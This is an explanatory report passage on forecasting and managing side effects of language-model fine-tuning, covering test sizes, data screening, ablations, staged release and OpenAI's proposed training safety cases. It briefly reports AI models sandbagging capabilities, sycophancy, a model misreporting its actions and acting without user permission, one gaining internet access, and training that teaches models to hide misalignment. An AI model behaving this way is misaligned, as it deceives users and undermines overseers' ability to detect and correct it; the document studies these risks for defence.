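A developer can sample replies from the starting model and see which ones the grader scores highest. If one reply in 1,000 contains a certain trick, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including it. A small sample gives little information about habits that are extremely rare at the start or that develop only after many updates. Forecasts don't always require knowing the replies, however. Gao and colleagues' law predicted the overall reward without predicting any particular reply.

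### From small runs to large ones

A trial run on a small model is much cheaper than a full run, but its results may not hold for the full run. Lourie and colleagues point out that the two most influential studies of how pretraining loss changes with scale reached contradictory conclusions. The earlier study recommended increasing the number of parameters much faster than the amount of data, so developers trained several early language models on too little text.

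Lourie and colleagues found that careless tuning explains much of the difficulty of predicting a larger model's loss from smaller ones. They used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, for each model size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss. With 64 combinations the relationship was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

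Small runs can therefore be more informative than people tend to think, at least for pretraining loss. Particular abilities are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that performance on most tasks doesn't follow a predictable curve as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite a figure of only 39% for the share of tasks that scale reliably. They limit their advice to experiments that change the model while keeping the data fixed, and expect experiments that change the data to need different techniques.

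The direct evidence is somewhat better for side effects, because most of Ye and colleagues' datasets had the same effect on all the other models they tried. However, even the largest of those models was small by commercial standards.

### Behaviour that tests miss

A forecast is useful only if someone can check it, but tests can miss the behaviour it concerns. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, a test with 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Tests can also miss behaviours that appear only after certain prompts, such as the misalignment that returned when a question mentioned an educational purpose.

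A model might also hide what it can do. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a more capable model can pass for a less capable one but not the other way round, so a good score proves an ability while a poor score doesn't rule it out. In their analysis, evaluations work well if more capable systems are also better aligned with the developer's aims. If more capable systems are less well aligned, the results don't help the developer, who can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

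These problems affect testing after training as much as forecasting before it, so they are not a reason to prefer testing. A forecast based on the data can also improve the tests. For example, someone who noticed that only the fish recipes contained poison would have a reason to ask the trained model about fishing.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

The claim that side effects are unpredictable can mean that no method could ever predict them, that today's methods can't, or that nobody has tried. The evidence for each of these is very different.

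Training is a calculation, so in principle anyone with the same data, settings, random numbers and hardware could find the result by repeating it. The claim that prediction is impossible is therefore interesting only if it means that no method using much less computation than training would work. None of the five objections proves this. No forecast can be complete, because the list of possible behaviours is open-ended, and random seeds can limit a forecast to probabilities, but useful predictions about a specific behaviour are still possible.

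The evidence that today's methods fall short is much stronger. Researchers who read Ye and colleagues' datasets did little better than chance, and for 19% of the datasets, all of Claude Opus 4.8's open-ended guesses missed the intended behaviour. But this claim can quickly become outdated. Experts did not expect emergent misalignment in early 2025, but by 2026 Mukherjee and colleagues could often predict how far unsafe advice would spread to a new subject after measuring it in the training subject.

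The GPT-4o update is the clearest case where the developer did not check for a side effect, because OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk but did not test for it. Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. Published experiments had already linked training for sales to deception, but Anthropic has not said whether it tried to predict the effects of its business training.

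## Planning model development when side effects are partly predictable

Developers can plan around side effects they can only partly predict. Even a rough forecast helps them decide what to test, how many test questions they need and whether to start a training run.

### Before training

A developer can begin by writing down each side effect they expect, how large it might be and how much of it they will accept. Suppose a company plans to fine-tune a customer-service model on warmer replies. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, such training raised errors by about 7 points on plain questions and 11 when the user stated a false belief. Shi and colleagues found that small models also lost accuracy after training on the original replies, so the company should compare its model with a control trained on those. Its record might look like this, with invented figures:

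| Behaviour | Forecast, compared with the control | Confidence in the forecast | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when the user states a false belief | 3 to 15 points more | 80% | 4 points |
| Errors on plain questions | 0 to 8 points more | 80% | 4 points |
| School mathematics score | 0 to 2 points lower | 90% | 5 points |

Most of the range in the first row is above the limit, so the company should change the data before it spends anything on training. It should also commit to the limits before training, because a team with a finished model has a strong reason to accept whatever loss it finds.

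The limits determine how large the tests must be. If both models get about 20% of answers wrong, the standard error of the difference between their error rates on n questions is about

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n)

With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is 2.5 points, so the test could easily miss a real rise of 4 points. With 3,200 questions, the standard error is 1 point. Giving both models the same questions and comparing them answer by answer usually reduces the number of questions needed.

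### Screening the data

The developer can also screen candidate datasets automatically. Suppose 2% are harmful, meaning that training on them would cause a serious side effect. Suppose also that the screen flags 90% of harmful datasets (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 datasets, 20 are harmful and the screen flags 18 of them. But it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 116 flagged datasets, or about 16%, are harmful.

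The screen still saves a lot of work. Reviewers find one harmful dataset in every six or seven they examine, instead of one in 50. If each review takes four hours, they need 464 hours rather than 4,000. Discarding every flagged dataset without review would save those 464 hours too, but the developer would lose 98 usable datasets to keep out 18 harmful ones. The screen misses two harmful datasets in either case.

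| Sensitivity | Specificity | Datasets flagged | Harmful share of those flagged | Harmful datasets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 116 | 16% | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 118 | 17% | 0 or 1 |
| 90% | 99% | 28 | 65% | 2 |
| 70% | 70% | 308 | 5% | 6 |

Because harmless datasets are much more common, better specificity reduces the reviewers' work far more than better sensitivity does. The bottom row is probably closest to what is possible today. Chen and colleagues' forecasting system was right 69.7% of the time when half the cases were failures, which would match that row if it made both kinds of error equally often. They say forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide training data selection in practice.

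Reading a flagged dataset may not show whether it is harmful, since the researchers in Ye and colleagues' study did little better than chance. Fine-tuning a small model on each flagged dataset and testing the result would be a better check. If this check also had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were unrelated to the first screen's, about 26 of the 116 datasets would remain flagged, and 16 of those would be harmful. Neither check would catch an effect that appears only when datasets are combined.

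### During training

Ablation runs can reveal such combined effects if the developer starts from the full recipe and removes one adjustment at a time. Testing each adjustment separately, as OpenAI did before combining them in the GPT-4o update, can miss these effects. Suppose three adjustments each push the model towards sycophancy by 0.4 units, and the behaviour appears only when the total exceeds 1. No adjustment causes sycophancy alone, but the three together do because they add up to 1.2. Removing any one lowers the total to 0.8 and the sycophancy disappears, which shows that all three contribute.

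Removing each of 20 components in turn takes 20 runs. If only one component causes the side effect, the developer can find it in at most five runs by removing half of the remaining candidates each time. If several components contribute, this search may find only one of them, or none.

The developer can run ablations with less compute by using smaller models or shorter runs, though the results may not carry over to the full run. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

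During the full run, the developer should test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, on behaviours that the training is not meant to change. These tests need to continue until the end of the run, because most of the loss of safety in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment came late. Asking checkpoints for confessions could also help. OpenAI sees confessions mainly as a way to monitor and diagnose models in training and in use.

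Keeping earlier checkpoints lets a developer return to a version of the model from before training damaged its behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. In internal tests, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about the actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. OpenAI hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model, which would avoid repeating the pretraining.

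### After training

Once the model is finished, the developer can compare the model's behaviour with the written forecast. If only four results out of ten fall within ranges that the developer gave 80% confidence, the developer should use wider ranges in future. The record should include runs in which nothing went wrong, because otherwise the developer can't tell how often its warnings were false.

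The developer can then release the model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

A staged release helps only if somebody measures the relevant side effects at each stage. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for download can't recall the copies.

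### Choosing a response to a trade-off

When a test reveals a trade-off, the developer has four main options.

| Response | What the developer needs to know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | Which component causes the loss, and what else it teaches | A wanted skill disappears as well |
| Repair its data | Which examples, or which features of them, cause the loss | The repair removes the benefit along with the harm |
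| Separate the objectives | How to score each quality, and which part of the output each score should adjust | The objectives still affect each other through shared parameters |
| Accept the cost | How large the loss is in real use, and who bears it | The loss is larger than the tests suggest |

Removing a training component requires the least understanding, because an ablation can show which component causes a side effect without showing why. Anthropic removed the business training, and Claude Opus 4.8 was then easier to cheat.

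Repairing the data lets a developer keep the component, but the developer has to identify the fault correctly. Zahraei and colleagues roughly halved the faithfulness gap in summaries by rebuilding the preference data. But when Chaurasia and colleagues repaired their honesty training, most of the gain in honesty disappeared along with the extra errors. A developer who tries a repair therefore has to remeasure both the benefit and the side effect.

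Separating the objectives works best when the two qualities appear in different parts of the output. Ma and colleagues could reward the answer and the stated confidence separately because the model writes one after the other. Warmth and accuracy are harder to separate, since the same sentence can be both warm and inaccurate.

A developer can reasonably accept a loss if it is within the limit set before training and the tests resemble real use. A loss of two points in translation may matter little in a coding assistant but a great deal in a translation service. Users can allow for the loss only if the developer tells them about it.

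Some developers may prefer to leave the component alone and add safety training afterwards. Chen and colleagues warn that doing this repeatedly can fit the model to the tests that revealed the problem, and may teach it to hide its misalignment. The model would then look better on those tests than it is. A developer who chooses this option should set some tests aside and use them only at the end.

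### What OpenAI changed after withdrawing the GPT-4o update

Before the update, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. In May 2025 it promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons not to launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

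OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs-up rating, though they may enjoy flattery as much as other users do. For smaller updates, OpenAI promised to publish known limitations along with the improvements.

The sycophancy tests address a side effect OpenAI already had reason to expect. Giving more weight to testers' impressions matters more for effects nobody has listed, because a person can notice that a model seems wrong without being able to name the problem. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't predict every issue and that real-world use would continue to reveal some. Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception, is consistent with the new policy.

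### The proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a requirement that applies earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea to training but describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

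Several of the guidelines would help with side effects. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that people and AI agents would review the training data, and that developers would adjust graders to penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines also include analysing earlier runs and holding pre-mortems, in which reviewers imagine that a run has failed and explain why. A pre-mortem can produce a written forecast that a developer could later check.

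According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the proposal, the guidelines would also have several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case. Any one of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence.

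OpenAI also aims not to let graders score a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. It expects that enough of this grading would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, although it found no clear sign of this in models whose reasoning it had graded by accident.

The proposal covers reinforcement learning, but the warm replies and the insecure code caused side effects when models were trained to imitate them. A developer who followed only the proposal's guidelines could still miss such effects. Much of the proposal deals with keeping AI agents inside their test environments, which limits the damage a misaligned model can do but does not predict how training will change it.

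thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of relying on a list of risks, and he wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would also give forecasters more data, since blocked attempts can reveal a change in behaviour before it causes harm.

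### Cost, delay and competition

These precautions cost money. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the model activity it covers, and that stricter security has caused significant costs and delays in research. However, most of that spending is meant to contain models that might break into other systems. Screening data and running ablations are separate expenses that may save money by preventing failed runs.

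Suppose the checks add 5% to the cost of a run. Without them, side effects would force the developer to repeat 20% of runs, at full cost. If the checks prevent 40% of those repeats, they save an average of

0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

of the cost of a run, so they pay for themselves. If they prevent only 10% of the repeats, they save 2% and don't. The calculation leaves out harm to users, which may justify checks that lose money.

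The delay can be substantial too. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September 2026. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, so the halt lasted less than a month. Forecasting need not halt training, because a team can screen data and write forecasts during an earlier run.

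A harder objection is that a careful developer may lose customers to a less careful one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes OpenAI's complaint that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. OpenAI proposes common standards so that developers who take more precautions don't fall behind, but it doesn't say how anyone would enforce them. The proposed standards also concern limits on very capable systems, not side effects such as sycophancy.

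Without common standards, competition could weaken a company's own rules. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But competition does not always prevent caution. Anthropic delayed pretraining new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

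Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid side effects that customers dislike. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman presented the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as normal, since the model would not have been good for users. This incentive is weaker for side effects that customers enjoy, such as flattery.

### Selecting data against a forecaster

A forecaster becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose or revise data. Suppose the team in the screening example rewrites all 116 flagged datasets until the screen passes them. The rewrites fix nine of the 18 harmful datasets in this group, but in the other nine they remove only the signs that the screen detects. The screen now passes all 1,000 datasets, although 11 are still harmful, including the two that it missed at the start. It might still catch 90% of the harmful datasets in a fresh collection.

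Ye and colleagues faced the same problem when they searched for natural-looking datasets with surprising effects. A search with enough attempts can find data that gets a high score from the judge model but lacks the intended qualities. They therefore used Gemma 4, an open model, as the judge during the search, then rescored the resulting datasets with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, which the search had not used.

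A developer can do the same by keeping a second forecaster out of the rewriting process. If this forecaster catches 60% of the 11 remaining harmful datasets, it will find six or seven. It may find fewer if it tends to miss the same datasets as the first, which could happen because people and language models had such overlap in Ye and colleagues' study.

The team can check the datasets that passed without relying on a forecaster's judgement by fine-tuning small models on a random sample of them and testing those models for side effects. With 11 harmful datasets in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. The team should take a new sample after each round of rewriting, because an earlier result is weak evidence about data that has since changed.
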